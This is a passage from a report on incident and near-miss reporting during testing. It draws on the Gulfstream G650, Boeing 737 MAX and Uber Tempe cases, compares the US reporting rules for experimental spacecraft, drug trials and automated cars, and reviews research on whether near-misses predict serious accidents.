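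Gulfstream had thoroughly analysed similar rolls on two earlier models. In one case the wingtip struck the runway, and in the other the aircraft landed hard. Both happened during certification tests, and Gulfstream's chief test pilot suggested that they might have got more attention because the FAA was involved. The G650's first two rolls caused no damage and happened with no regulator involved. In general, the less damage a near-miss does, the less likely anyone is to investigate it, even if its cause is just as dangerous.

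A week before the March roll, the engineers had also raised the angle at which the stick shaker warned of a stall, because the shaker kept interrupting tests. At the old setting, it would have gone off during that roll, which might have made the team take the stall more seriously. It would still have gone off too late to warn the crew in April, because the old threshold would have been 11.6° on that flight.

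### An impossible speed and a tight schedule

The crews were raising the nose sharply because the aircraft kept exceeding a target speed. Gulfstream had promised customers that the G650 could use a 6,000-foot runway. To do this, the aircraft had to be flying fairly slowly when it reached a height of 35 feet, because gaining more speed uses up more runway. In all 11 take-offs completed on the day of the accident, it passed that height 4 to 12 knots too fast.

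The team responded by changing how the pilots raised the nose, but the target speed was too low. Engineers had chosen the lowest speed the regulations allowed and derived related speeds partly from an older aircraft. In February a test pilot had suggested a faster target, but nobody formally considered it. After the accident, Gulfstream raised the target for that test from 135 to 150 knots. A 5% increase in engine thrust helped the company keep to the runway length it had promised.

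Data from the November tests could have exposed the error, but the lead engineer had to run the tests as well as write up the results. The engineer finished a draft about a week before the accident, and the group that set the target speeds did not review it until a month afterwards.

The day before the accident, the same engineer had told the team to stop a take-off if the nose reached 11° during the initial part. The next morning, the nose reached 11° half a second after lift-off in one test. An engineer on the ground said the angle was a little high, and the crew said they were trying to reach the target speed. The written test instructions did not include the limit, and team members disagreed about how long such limits applied.

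Gulfstream had publicly promised FAA certification by the third quarter of 2011. Two days before the accident, the FAA complained in a letter about an "overly aggressive schedule". One Gulfstream director later said managers had avoided extending the schedule because people would then "take it a little bit easier". Gulfstream denied that schedule pressure had contributed to the accident, but acknowledged that its ambitious schedule might have made people reluctant to challenge assumptions. The NTSB concluded that schedule pressure had likely contributed to the poor investigation of the rolls. The evidence that such pressure affected safety is stronger than at Three Mile Island 2, where investigators found financial incentives but no sign that they had affected safety. Gulfstream's principal engineer for aircraft performance said the company had not used a computer model of the take-off to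 check the target speeds because of the effort needed to develop one.

Gulfstream had a formal system for reporting design problems but none for operational events during test flights. The head of the G650 programme and the company's senior vice president for engineering and testing told investigators that they had not heard of either roll. The safety review board, which had approved the tests, did not meet again after either roll.

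### What the NTSB asked for

The NTSB can recommend changes but cannot order them. It made ten recommendations after the accident:

- The FAA should warn manufacturers about the possible loss of lift near the ground, help to write guidance on test operations and safety programmes, add the safety guidance to its own rules for test flights, and ask airports to prepare for high-risk tests.
- The Flight Test Safety Committee, a volunteer body founded by three professional societies, should write the guidance with the FAA and encourage its members to alert airport firefighters before dangerous tests.
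- Gulfstream should have outside experts audit its safety system before its next major test programme, and share what it learned from building that system.

None of these would oblige a manufacturer to tell outsiders about an unexpected event during a test.

The NTSB asked for replies within 90 days, according to *NTSB issues flight test safety recommendations* by AOPA, an American pilots' association. The committee sent what it called its initial response, *NTSB Recommendations A-12-59/A-12-60/A-12-61* (2014), more than two years later. It had asked manufacturers to contribute their best practices, but the FAA had declined to co-author the request. The committee considered all three recommendations still open.

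*Flight Test Operational Guidance*, published in February 2017, advises teams to name the people who will monitor critical measurements, to let any team member call off a test, and to stop when results don't match predictions. It also recommends reviews at set points in the programme, like the hold points in reactor commissioning, and a separate review after a critical event. It advises against assigning blame in reports. Manufacturers are not required to follow the guidance.

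After the March roll, the Gulfstream team suspended take-offs with one engine idling, but only until the yaw damper was working again. A rule to stop after unexpected events would not have been enough, because someone outside the team also needed to check whether its explanation of the roll fitted the data.

Gulfstream itself acted sooner, adding a section on reporting accidents and incidents to its test manual by November 2011. It later hired a safety officer who reports to the company's president, and changed the stall warning to account for height above the ground.

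### Ten seconds in a simulator

Boeing added software called MCAS to the 737 MAX because the aircraft's engines, which were larger than the previous model's and placed differently, made it less stable in some conditions. MCAS pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the angle of attack was too high, but it relied on one sensor at a time. False readings triggered it repeatedly before two airliners crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board.

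In late 2012, a Boeing test pilot faced an unwanted activation of MCAS in a simulator. The pilot took more than ten seconds to respond, while FAA guidance assumes that pilots will react within four. The pilot judged the result "catastrophic", meaning that a real aircraft could have been lost.

The majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure described the session in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Between 2015 and 2018, Boeing noted the result in at least six internal documents about MCAS requirements, including one written after the FAA had approved the aircraft. Four of the Boeing employees who knew about it were authorised representatives, who check designs on the FAA's behalf while employed by Boeing. The staff found no evidence that any of the four had told the FAA, or that Boeing had told its customers.

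Boeing was not required to disclose the result, but the committee's staff called its silence inexcusable and argued for a disclosure requirement. Boeing told them it could find no record of sharing the result with the FAA. Michael Teal, the former chief engineer of the 737 MAX project, said he had not known about the test until he prepared for his interview in 2020, but had always known that such a failure would be catastrophic if pilots did not intervene. Stephen Dickson, the head of the FAA, said much the same of the agency. The test, however, had shown that a professional test pilot might not intervene in time.

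One slow response does not show how quickly most pilots would react. Boeing later decided that pilots could respond within four seconds, and partly for that reason rated the failure "major" rather than something worse, according to Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds*. Boeing then gave MCAS more power over the aircraft and let it operate in more conditions, without repeating the safety assessments. Boeing should have given the 2012 result more weight after those changes. It has since acknowledged that its assumptions about response times were wrong, CBS News reported.

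The result was also relevant to an FAA decision after the first crash. In December 2018 the agency estimated that, unless Boeing fixed MCAS, the fleet would have more than 15 fatal crashes over about 30 years. It assumed that one pilot in 100 would fail to respond properly. If the true figure were one in ten, the same method would give more than 150 crashes. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and the second crash came three months later. The agency had already reminded pilots of the emergency procedure when it made its estimate, so the 2012 session did not directly test its assumption, but the result was still a good reason to check it.

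In a presentation to the FAA that same month, Boeing listed several gaps in its analysis of MCAS but concluded that none of them violated the rules. The FAA reached the same conclusion in its own review in early 2019. The 2012 session was not a near-miss, because nobody could have been hurt in the simulator, so a rule that covered only near-misses would not have required Boeing to report it. To cover the session, a disclosure rule would have to include test results that contradict a safety assumption.

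### How competitors share lessons

Test pilots and engineers from rival companies meet through professional societies, chiefly the Society of Experimental Test Pilots and the Society of Flight Test Engineers. The Flight Test Safety Committee holds one workshop a year in the United States and one in Europe, and passes on the most relevant talks to the societies' larger meetings. In 2014 its board included people from Boeing, Airbus, Bombardier, Gulfstream and the FAA.

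NASA hosts the Flight Test Safety Database, where engineers can look up a type of test, its hazards and ways to reduce them. An entry based on the G650 might list a stall near the ground as a hazard of take-offs with one engine idling, and advise the team to stop after any unexplained roll. This would help another company plan the same test, but companies would have to share reports of individual events to learn how often such rolls happen and how the first team came to reject the right explanation.

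Test planners also have to use what is already known. Gulfstream's hazard analysis for the fatal test did not mention rolls or stalls near the ground, although they had happened to earlier Gulfstream aircraft. The committee's 2017 guidance calls a search for past lessons "non-negotiable" when planning a test, but the committee cannot enforce this.

Companies have reasons not to share near-misses. According to the NTSB, many manufacturers treat their developmental testing procedures as trade secrets. An account of a serious problem could also help a competitor or worry customers. Operators of experimental spacecraft must report certain mishaps to the FAA, but Gulfstream was free not to disclose the G650's first two rolls.

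Since 1976 NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a confidential way to report safety problems, on behalf of the FAA. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can submit reports, and NASA removes identifying details before adding the reports to a public database. The FAA does not use these reports to punish people, except in cases involving accidents or crimes. It also generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days. This is a form of protected reporting, in which rules shield the people who report or the content of their reports.

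Test pilots can use the system too, but it suits them poorly. An unexpected roll during a test usually breaks no rule, so pilots gain little from protection against FAA penalties. Anonymity is also hard to preserve. Gulfstream was flying only five experimental G650s, and colleagues could easily have recognised a description of either roll. A pilot who reported one might have had more to fear from the company than from the FAA. NASA can pass on a warning about a hazard but cannot make a manufacturer investigate it.

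## Legal duties to report during trials, 2007 to 2026

Gulfstream broke no rule by not sharing the G650's first two rolls outside the company. But companies that test experimental spacecraft, new medicines or automated cars in the United States must by law report certain events before a regulator has approved the product. A spacecraft company may have to report a fault even if it hurt nobody. Drug companies must report suspected harm to patients, and car companies must report mainly crashes.

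### Anomalies in experimental spacecraft

A suborbital rocket climbs towards space and comes down again without going into orbit. Since FAA's *Experimental Permits for Reusable Suborbital Rockets* (2007), a company can test a reusable one under an experimental permit instead of a full licence, but it may not carry paying customers. An anomaly is roughly anything that departs from what the company expected while checking or operating a system. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Anomaly recording, reporting and implementation of corrective actions*, known as section 437.73, a permit holder must:

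1. record every anomaly that affects a safety-critical system, process, facility or piece of support equipment;
2. identify all the root causes and carry out all the corrective actions;
3. report some of the anomalies to the FAA, with the corrective action for each;
4. carry out each corrective action before the next flight.

The third duty covers systems the company needs to comply with three other sections of *14 CFR Part 437*, which deal with hazard analysis, containment within the operating area, and limits on key flight-safety events, such as the ignition of a rocket engine. These sections protect the public, so the company must tell the FAA about a steering fault that could carry the rocket out of its test area. It does not have to report a cabin fault that endangers only the pilot.

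Section 437.73 sets no deadline in days for the report. The fourth duty matters more because it acts as a hold point before every flight. Under such a rule, Gulfstream would have had to find the causes of the G650's first roll before flying again. But a company that believes a wrong explanation, as Gulfstream's team did after the second roll, can think it has complied. *Public safety responsibility* (2011), in the Code of Federal Regulations, lets the FAA demand further analysis of an anomaly, but FAA staff would first need a reason to doubt the company's account.

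The permit rules were still in force in July 2026, according to the eCFR's *Experimental Permits*. Serious mishaps now fall under separate rules that also cover licensed launches. A company must notify the FAA immediately of a death or serious injury and of other mishaps within 24 hours, and it must send a written preliminary report within five days. The FAA can fine a company that breaks the rules, or suspend or revoke its permit.

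Few companies have flown on these permits, and the FAA does not routinely publish their anomaly reports, so outsiders cannot tell how well the duty works. The best-documented accident under a permit is the loss of SpaceShipTwo, a rocket plane that Scaled Composites was testing over California. On 31 October 2014, the co-pilot unlocked its movable tail too early. Aerodynamic forces pushed the tail up and the craft broke apart, killing the co-pilot and seriously injuring the pilot. The NTSB's report, *In-Flight Breakup During Test Flight* (2015), found that Scaled had not considered that this single mistake could destroy the vehicle. The FAA had noticed that the company's hazard analysis did not properly cover human error, and had granted a waiver Scaled had not requested.

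Anomaly reports would have closed that gap only if somebody had already made the same mistake and survived. Section 437.73 does not require anyone to tell other companies about anomalies. The NTSB also asked the FAA to work with the industry on a database of lessons from commercial space mishaps, to which companies would contribute voluntarily.

### Suspected reactions in drug trials

A sponsor is the company or institution responsible for a drug trial, and investigators are the doctors who run it at each site. In the United States, a sponsor must report a reaction to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) if it passes three tests:

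- It is serious, for example because the patient died or went to hospital.
- It is unexpected, meaning that the sponsor's existing information on the drug does not list it, or not at that severity.
- It is suspected, meaning that there is a reasonable possibility that the drug caused it.

The first test also covers some narrow escapes. According to FDA's *IND Application Reporting* (IND stands for investigational new drug), doctors may count an event as serious if it could have led to death or a hospital stay and the patient might need treatment to prevent that. But the event must have affected the patient's health. If a nurse gives a trial patient ten times the planned dose and the patient feels nothing, the error is a near-miss, but there is no reaction to report.

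The sponsor has 15 calendar days to report the reaction, or seven if it was fatal or life-threatening. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the 15 days start when the sponsor determines that the information qualifies for reporting, but in the FDA's summary they start when the sponsor first receives it. The difference could matter if a sponsor spends weeks deciding whether the drug caused a reaction. Sponsors must also report worrying findings from other studies and from animal or laboratory tests, and a rise in the rate of a known serious reaction.

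The report goes to the FDA and to every investigator the sponsor supplies with the drug, including those in its other trials. It must identify the sponsor's earlier reports of similar reactions and analyse the new reaction in light of them. No other rule in this section requires a company to warn the people running its other tests. However, the duty covers only the company's own drug, so a competitor testing a similar molecule may not learn of the reaction. If a sponsor fails to report, the FDA can stop the trial or withdraw permission for it.

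The European Union has nearly the same deadlines. Under its Clinical Trials Regulation, which has applied since January 2022, investigators normally tell the sponsor about a serious adverse event within 24 hours. The sponsor then has 15 days, or seven for fatal and life-threatening cases, to enter a suspected unexpected serious reaction in EudraVigilance, a database run by the European Medicines Agency. The agency passes the report to the national regulators concerned, and each country sets its own penalties.

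EU law requires sponsors to report more of the events that have caused no reaction. They have 15 days to report other unexpected events that change the trial's balance of benefit and risk. They have seven days to report a serious breach of the rules or the trial plan, meaning one likely to significantly affect patients' safety and rights or the reliability of the data. The tenfold overdose could well count as a serious breach.

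### Reports that told doctors little

Until the 2010 reform, the Code of Federal Regulations required sponsors to report any serious and unexpected experience "associated with" the drug. Many people in trials are already very ill, and some will die or go to hospital whatever they take. Sponsors often reported such events one at a time, and an investigator who reads that a patient in another city had a heart attack cannot tell from that one case whether the drug caused it.

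In a hypothetical trial, 1,000 patients receive a new drug and 1,000 receive a placebo. Over a year, 60 people on the drug have heart attacks, against 40 on the placebo. The investigators would learn almost nothing from 60 separate letters, because most of the 60 patients would have had a heart attack anyway. Comparing the two groups is far more useful, because a gap this large would arise by chance only about one time in 20.

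The reform by the FDA (2010) asked sponsors for evidence of a causal link before they sent a report. That evidence can take several forms:

- a single case, if the event is rare and drugs are a well-known cause of it, as with some severe skin reactions;
- one or more cases of an event that is rare in the patients concerned, such as a torn tendon;
- a comparison of groups, if the event is common in those patients anyway.

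The drawback of comparing groups is that someone has to know who is taking the drug. Trials usually hide this so that expectations do not distort the results. Sponsors can give the comparison to a separate committee.

Many expedited reports were still uninformative after the reform. Jarow and colleagues at the FDA checked the reform's effect in *The Majority of Expedited Investigational New Drug Safety Reports Are Uninformative* (2016). The agency's cancer and blood-disease office had received an average of 17,686 expedited reports a year from 2006 to 2014. The researchers examined a random sample of 160 reports and judged only 22 (14%) to be informative.

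With a sample of 160, the true share of useful reports could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 20%. The study also covers only one office, and its patients have an unusually high number of serious events from their illness, so the share may be higher elsewhere. Even so, a busy doctor who receives six useless reports for every useful one will probably start to skim them. Sponsors most likely kept sending them because the FDA can punish a company for leaving out a report but has little reason to punish one for sending too many, and a new definition does not change that incentive.

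The FDA revised its public guidance on safety reports again in June 2026, according to Pharma Now's *FDA IND Safety Reporting Requirements 21 CFR 312.32* (2026). The four kinds of reportable finding did not change.

### Uber's test cars before the Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across the road. The NTSB found in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. But the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and each time it discarded the record of her earlier path. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. The test driver, who was supposed to watch the road, was looking at a phone.

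NTSB investigators found that Uber's test cars had already been in 37 crashes and incidents while in automated mode, between September 2016 and March 2018:

| What happened | Number |
|---|---|
| another vehicle hit the test car from behind | 25 |
| another vehicle sideswiped the test car | 8 |
| the test car hit something | 2 |
| a pedestrian damaged the stationary test car | 2 |

In one of the two cases where the test car hit something, it struck a bent post sticking out of a bicycle lane. In the other, the test driver took over to avoid an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car.

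None of the 37 events, as the investigators described them, involved a person whom the software had failed to recognise, so even a complete set of crash reports would have given little warning of the fault that killed Herzberg. Someone reading this list might conclude that the main danger came from other people's driving. Records of harmless failures would have been more useful. These would include each time the software changed its classification of a person in the road, or the test driver braked for someone the car was not going to avoid.

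Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's test operations, sent executives an e-mail that the news site The Information published in December 2018. Miller wrote that a test car had been damaged nearly every other day in February, described a car that had driven onto a sidewalk, and complained that nobody had looked at the incident report for days. The NTSB's figure works out to about two events a month, far fewer than Miller's, perhaps because Miller also counted minor scrapes and damage during manual driving. At Three Mile Island, too, a warning reached senior people in the week before the accident.

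Arizona did not require Uber to report any of this. The company had moved its test cars there from San Francisco in December 2016, after California cancelled their registrations because Uber had refused to apply for a test permit. The permit would have required Uber to report collisions and any occasion when a test driver took over.

### Disengagement reports in California

California has required reports of "disengagements" since 2014. The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* defined one as a switch out of automated mode because the technology failed or safety required the test driver to take over. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) published the companies' reports every year. The last set covers more than 9 million test miles between December 2024 and November 2025, according to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California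 Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026).

Journalists used the reports to rank companies, although the DMV said they were not suitable for that. If one company tells its test drivers to take over whenever they feel unsure, and another tells them to wait until the last moment, the first will report more disengagements even if the cars are identical. The ranking therefore rewarded companies for taking over late, which a safety rule should discourage. A company can also improve its figures by testing on easy roads.

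Crude counts may still expose a very bad programme even when they cannot separate two good ones. The New York Times reported in March 2018 that Uber was struggling to reach its target of 13 miles per intervention in Arizona, while Waymo's test cars in California averaged about 5,600. Different instructions to test drivers could hardly explain a gap that large.

California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) nevertheless concluded that disengagement reports gave no meaningful insight into safety, because they included routine and precautionary takeovers. The state adopted new rules on 28 April 2026, as announced in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The new reports on failures, stranded cars and hard braking became compulsory 120 days after the rules took effect. Companies now report:

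- **System failures.** Each month, a company lists every time a test driver took over because a malfunction kept the system from driving reliably. It must do so even if a simulation suggests that nothing bad would have happened.
- **Hard braking.** The car has to slow by at least 3 metres per second, for example from 40 to 33 miles per hour, while braking at more than about half the acceleration of gravity for half a second. The road must have a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or more.
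- **Stranded vehicles.** This applies to cars without a test driver that stop in traffic and need someone to move them.
- **Miles driven.** Regulators need these to turn the other counts into rates.
- **Collisions.** The DMV receives the full federal crash report by the federal deadline. If the federal government cancels its order, the 2025 version continues to apply in California.

The braking reports are the closest thing to a near-miss record in American road law. Each must include the object the car's software identified as the reason for braking, the distance to it and the closing speed. "No recognized object" is an option, so regulators can see when cars brake for nothing. Computers can detect these events automatically, so companies have less discretion over what counts as one.

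However, the measure does not count cars that should have braked and did not, as in Tempe, or cover roads with lower speed limits, where cars meet many pedestrians. The old rule required a company to report a disengagement when a test driver braked for a person the software had misjudged, but the new rule requires it to report the takeover only if the misjudgement counts as a system failure. The California DMV lists the actions of other road users among the possible causes of a failure, which suggests a broad reading, but companies will probably prefer a narrow one.

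California also uses the reports to decide which companies may move to the next stage of testing. Before testing vehicles without a driver, a company must complete 50,000 miles with one, or 500,000 for heavy trucks. It then submits its system failures, collisions and relevant hard-braking events from the previous year with its application. This requirement is much like a hold point in reactor commissioning. The DMV can also limit a company's fleet, hours or area, or suspend or revoke its permit, and it must act immediately if it finds an imminent hazard. After a suspension, the company must explain how it has dealt with the problem before it can test again.

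### The federal crash order

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) first ordered companies to report crashes of automated cars in June 2021. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), covers prototypes as well as cars on sale. It applies if the automation was on at any time during the crash or in the 30 seconds before it.

A company has five days to report a crash if someone died or went to hospital, an air bag opened, or any vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For fully automated systems, including those with a test driver on board, the same deadline applies if a vehicle had to be towed away. The company must also report these systems' lesser crashes monthly, generally those with more than $1,000 of damage. Below that amount, it must still report a crash if its car hit something or was the only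 vehicle involved. The reporting period starts when the company hears an allegation of a crash, even if it has not checked the facts.

The second amendment created a five-day deadline for reporting less serious crashes (Walters and Watkins, 2023, *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes*), but the worst crashes had to be reported within one day. The third amendment abolished the one-day deadline and ended the duty to report many minor crashes in which another vehicle hit the automated car, so most of the crashes on Uber's list might not need a report today. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department Keeps in Place Vital Car Crash Reporting Program* welcomed the decision to keep the order but criticised these exemptions and the lack of serious measures against underreporting.

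NHTSA publishes the reports every month. A company may ask the agency to withhold the three items from which another developer could learn most: the software version, whether the car was operating within its intended conditions, and the written account of the crash.

Fines can reach $27,874 a day for each violation, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations. Actual fines have been much smaller. In October 2023 a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco whom another car had knocked down, then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise left the dragging out of its first reports to NHTSA. It later agreed to pay a $1.5 million civil penalty and, in a criminal case over a false report, a $500,000 fine. California also suspended Cruise's permits, which probably hurt the company more because it took the driverless cars off the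 state's roads.

In 2026 NHTSA asked for public comments on extending its collection of crash reports. It left the order requiring these reports unchanged, and explained in *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) that requiring reports of near-misses would increase the burden on companies. It estimated that the existing requirements take about 110 companies a total of 19,208 hours a year, roughly the work of ten full-time employees.

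Near-miss reports could far outnumber crash reports. NHTSA expects about 5,425 reportable crashes of fully automated systems a year, at two hours per report. If there were ten reportable near-misses for every crash, and each took as long to write up, the industry would need another 108,500 hours a year, or more than 50 full-time employees. That is still modest for an industry of this size, and automatic records like California's would take less work. The stronger objection, familiar from drug trials, is that agency staff have to read the reports and find the few that matter.

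NHTSA plans to replace the order, which expires in 2028, with a permanent regulation. Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, asked Congress for mandatory safety management systems and national data-sharing. The Department of Transportation's September 2026 strategy keeps crash reporting as part of its oversight, according to Mondaq's *The Road Ahead For Driverless Vehicles* (2026). NHTSA also wants federal requirements to replace differing state laws, which could put California's braking reports at risk.

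### Three reporting regimes compared

Of the three regimes, only the spacecraft rule requires corrective action before the next test, only the drug rule requires a company to warn the people running its other trials, and only the car rules make most of the reports public. Where the rules set deadlines, most are far shorter than the roughly ten weeks a company building a US reactor has to give its first notice of a defect.

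| | Experimental spacecraft | Drug trials | Automated cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | anomaly in a system that protects the public | serious, unexpected, suspected reaction | crash; in California also system failure or hard braking during tests |
| Deadline | none in days, but correction before the next flight | 15 days, or 7 if fatal or life-threatening | 5 days for serious crashes, monthly for most other reports |
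| Recipient | FAA | FDA; in the EU, the EudraVigilance database | NHTSA; in California also the DMV |
| Onward sharing | none required | all investigators using the sponsor's drug (US) | public crash data, with some details withheld |
| Penalty | fine, or loss of the permit | halt to the trial, or loss of permission for it | federal fine; in California, limits on testing or loss of the permit |
| Events without harm | yes, if they affect such a system | rarely in the US, more often in the EU | only in California |

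## Research on whether near-miss reporting works, 2000 to 2026

NHTSA does not require companies to report near-misses, because reporting would be too much work for them. Whether it would be worth the work depends on whether small events help predict large ones and whether anyone acts on the warning. Researchers have studied both questions, but almost always in systems in normal operation, such as mines, power plants and airlines, and hardly ever during testing.

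### Heinrich's triangle

In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, published the best-known claim about small accidents. After analysing about 50,000 incidents, he concluded that for every accident that caused a major injury, 29 caused minor injuries and 300 caused none. Safety managers draw these figures as a triangle with the major injury at the top. Many have taken it to mean that the ratio is roughly fixed and that small and large accidents have the same causes, so preventing the small ones will also prevent the large ones.

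Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, review criticism of the ideas that accidents of differing severity occur in a fixed ratio and have the same causes. Heinrich's data are not available, so nobody can check his ratio. One group found no fixed ratio in healthcare. Fred Manuele, a safety consultant, argued that fatal accidents often happen without smaller ones first. Studies disagree about causes. Saloniemi and Oksanen found that minor and fatal accidents had different causes, while Wright and van der Schaaf found similar causes for accidents and near-misses on British railways.

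Even a constant ratio would not prove that the causes are the same, because a company with twice as many workers will have about twice as many accidents of every kind.

Critics also point to national figures. The rate of recordable injuries at American workplaces fell from 8.5 per 200,000 working hours in 1993 to 3.0 in 2016, according to EHS Today's *New Campbell Institute Report Reinvents Safety Triangle*, but 5,190 workers died in 2016, the most in eight years. This compares a rate with a count, which can rise just because more people are working. ISHN's *Preventing death on the job* makes a fairer comparison, reporting that total injuries kept falling between 2003 and 2006 while the rate of fatal injuries did not change. But that period is short, and national totals cannot show whether deaths happen at the workplaces with the most small events.

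### Deaths in American mines

Yorio and Moore tested whether a mine's small events in one year predicted a death there in the next. They used government records from 2000 to 2012 covering 27,446 American mines in normal operation. In 668 cases, a mine had at least one death in a year.

One study of mines counted as near-misses the events that mines must report by law even if nobody is hurt, such as an unplanned roof fall or a fire that burns for more than 30 minutes. Mines that had a death averaged 1.76 of these events the year before, compared with 0.12 at other mines. Much of this gap comes from size, because large mines have more near-misses and more deaths. Per 200,000 working hours, the averages were 1.21 at mines that had a death and 0.18 at the others.

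The researchers then estimated how much each extra event multiplied the odds of a death the following year. An odds ratio of 1.08 means the odds rise by 8%.

| Event in the previous year | Number recorded | Odds ratio, taken alone | Odds ratio, allowing for hours worked and the other events |
|---|---|---|---|
| permanently disabling injury | 1,613 | 6.63 | 1.37 |
| injury with days off or restricted work | 99,643 | 1.10 | 1.01 (may be chance) |
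| other reportable injury | 47,643 | 1.19 | 1.01 (may be chance) |
| no injury | 22,140 | 1.08 | 1.02 |

The most serious injuries were the strongest warning and near-misses the weakest, as the triangle would suggest. But the two middle rows are in the wrong order, and their effect almost disappears in the last column. When Yorio and Moore sorted mines by the number of working days lost instead, the results fit the triangle better. They concluded that no fixed ratio exists, and that reducing small events should reduce deaths by an unknown amount.

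They also calculated that about 83 near-misses raise the risk as much as one disabling injury. That figure is too high, because odds ratios multiply. At 1.08 per near-miss, 25 near-misses multiply the odds by more than the 6.63 for one disabling injury.

The near-misses still predicted deaths after the adjustment, but the ordinary injuries did not. This is probably because about three quarters of the near-misses were falls of rock from the roof or the working face, which could easily have killed someone. A strained back may keep a miner off work for two weeks, but it has little to do with whether the roof is sound. An organisation that wants early warning should therefore start from the accidents it fears and collect the near-misses that could lead to them.

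The study is limited because mines may hide some of their near-misses, and the researchers did not examine causes or test whether investigating a roof fall prevents a later death.

### Small and large events at nuclear plants

Nuclear plants collect reports of minor events on the same assumption. Simic, Banov and Peric, in *Are Events with Different Significance correlated?*, noted in 2019 that the link between minor events and the causes of accidents was less clear than people supposed. *Correlation between events with different safety significance in nuclear power plants* (2022) analysed groups of events from six databases, again from plants in operation. Minor and serious events were correlated, but less strongly than might be expected, and the strength differed between databases. Some of that difference may come from reporting rules, since changing a reporting threshold alters the number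 of minor events recorded without making any plant safer. The 2022 paper leaves the question of whether minor and serious events share causes to later work.

Pazsit and Avdic studied the full range of nuclear events, at power plants and other facilities, and found that their severity may follow a power law. Under a power law, each tenfold increase in severity makes events rarer by the same factor. If so, the industry could use its many small events to estimate how often to expect a very large one. A single plant would learn less, because the law does not show which of its small events could grow. The times between events fitted an exponential distribution, as expected if events occur independently at a steady rate. In that case, a long quiet period does not make an accident less likely the next day.

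Such statistics are hard to apply to testing because a mine does similar work for years, while a test team changes the system between tests and may run each test only once. The team can learn more by working out what each unexpected event could have led to, as the NRC's precursor analysts do.

### Learning the wrong lesson from luck

Near-miss reports help only if readers recognise the danger in them. Dillon and Tinsley (2008) argued in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* that people tend to count a near-miss as a success and so feel safer afterwards. They suggested that the risk people feel can fall while the risk they could calculate stays the same.

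To test this, Dillon and Tinsley had students operate a simulated Mars rover whose wheels could fail. The students chose each day's operations, could look up estimates of wheel damage, and were paid according to the results. In one experiment, all the students saw the same failure data, and the one group that also read a paragraph about earlier near-misses took more risk.

It can be reasonable to feel safer after a good result, because each success is slight evidence of safety when nobody knows how dangerous something is. But a few successes, such as the four good coolant pumps at Vogtle 3, are weak evidence. Both groups of students had the same failure data, so the near-misses gave the second group little reason to change its estimate.

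In later studies, risk professionals made the same mistake as the students playing a game, according to Newswise's *Disaster Near Misses Can Produce Sense of Security*. Both professionals and members of the public took fewer precautions against hurricanes and floods if they had been through a near-miss.

Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that a near-miss can lead people to take more risk or less, depending on how they see it. They defined a near-miss as a good outcome that depended on chance, and used tasks about a household facing a hurricane and an oil rig threatened by a storm. People made riskier decisions when they thought of near-misses as "disasters that did not occur" (abstract, quoted in Schneier, 2015, *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*). They took more precautions when they thought of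 a near-miss as a disaster that almost happened.

The researchers call the reassuring kind of near-miss "resilient" and the alarming kind "vulnerable". AIHA's *Interpreting Near Misses*, from an American association of workplace health specialists, points out that these are mostly two ways of seeing the same event. At Davis-Besse, the crew did good work in finding the open valve in time, but they were also lucky that the reactor was at low power. A report that mentions only the crew's good work will reassure its readers.

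The wording of a report can therefore affect how people respond to it. Suppose a test aircraft rolls sharply just after take-off. One report reads "The aircraft rolled 8° and the crew recovered." Another adds "A slightly larger roll would have put the wingtip on the runway." Any reporting form can include a prompt for that second sentence. But the writer has to be able to justify it, because managers will stop believing the warnings if every small fault is described as a near-disaster.

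In *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal*, researchers gave 298 people an online questionnaire and found that people also differ in whether they tend to see near-misses as signs of vulnerability or resilience. These tendencies helped to predict how people would respond to an imagined near-disaster. If one manager screens all of a project's reports, that manager's tendency could determine which ones get investigated, which is a reason to have several people screen them.

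None of these experiments took place during a real test programme, but they are probably the near-miss research most relevant to testing, because they examine how people judge a single event. Gulfstream's team, for example, had only two unexplained rolls to consider and found a reassuring explanation for each.

### Which near-misses airlines learned from

Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016), in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses*, examined whether real organisations make the same mistake. They studied 64 American airlines in normal service from 1990 to 2007. They statistically compared each airline with itself over time, so that lasting differences between airlines would not distort the result.

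Airlines improved after their own accidents and those of other airlines. They also improved after near-misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after those that gave no clear warning of serious danger. According to Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder*, a near-miss led to improvement if it belonged to a recognised category that was known to have caused accidents before. Newswise reported that airlines tended to overlook near-misses such as an aircraft rolling along the runway when it should be standing still.

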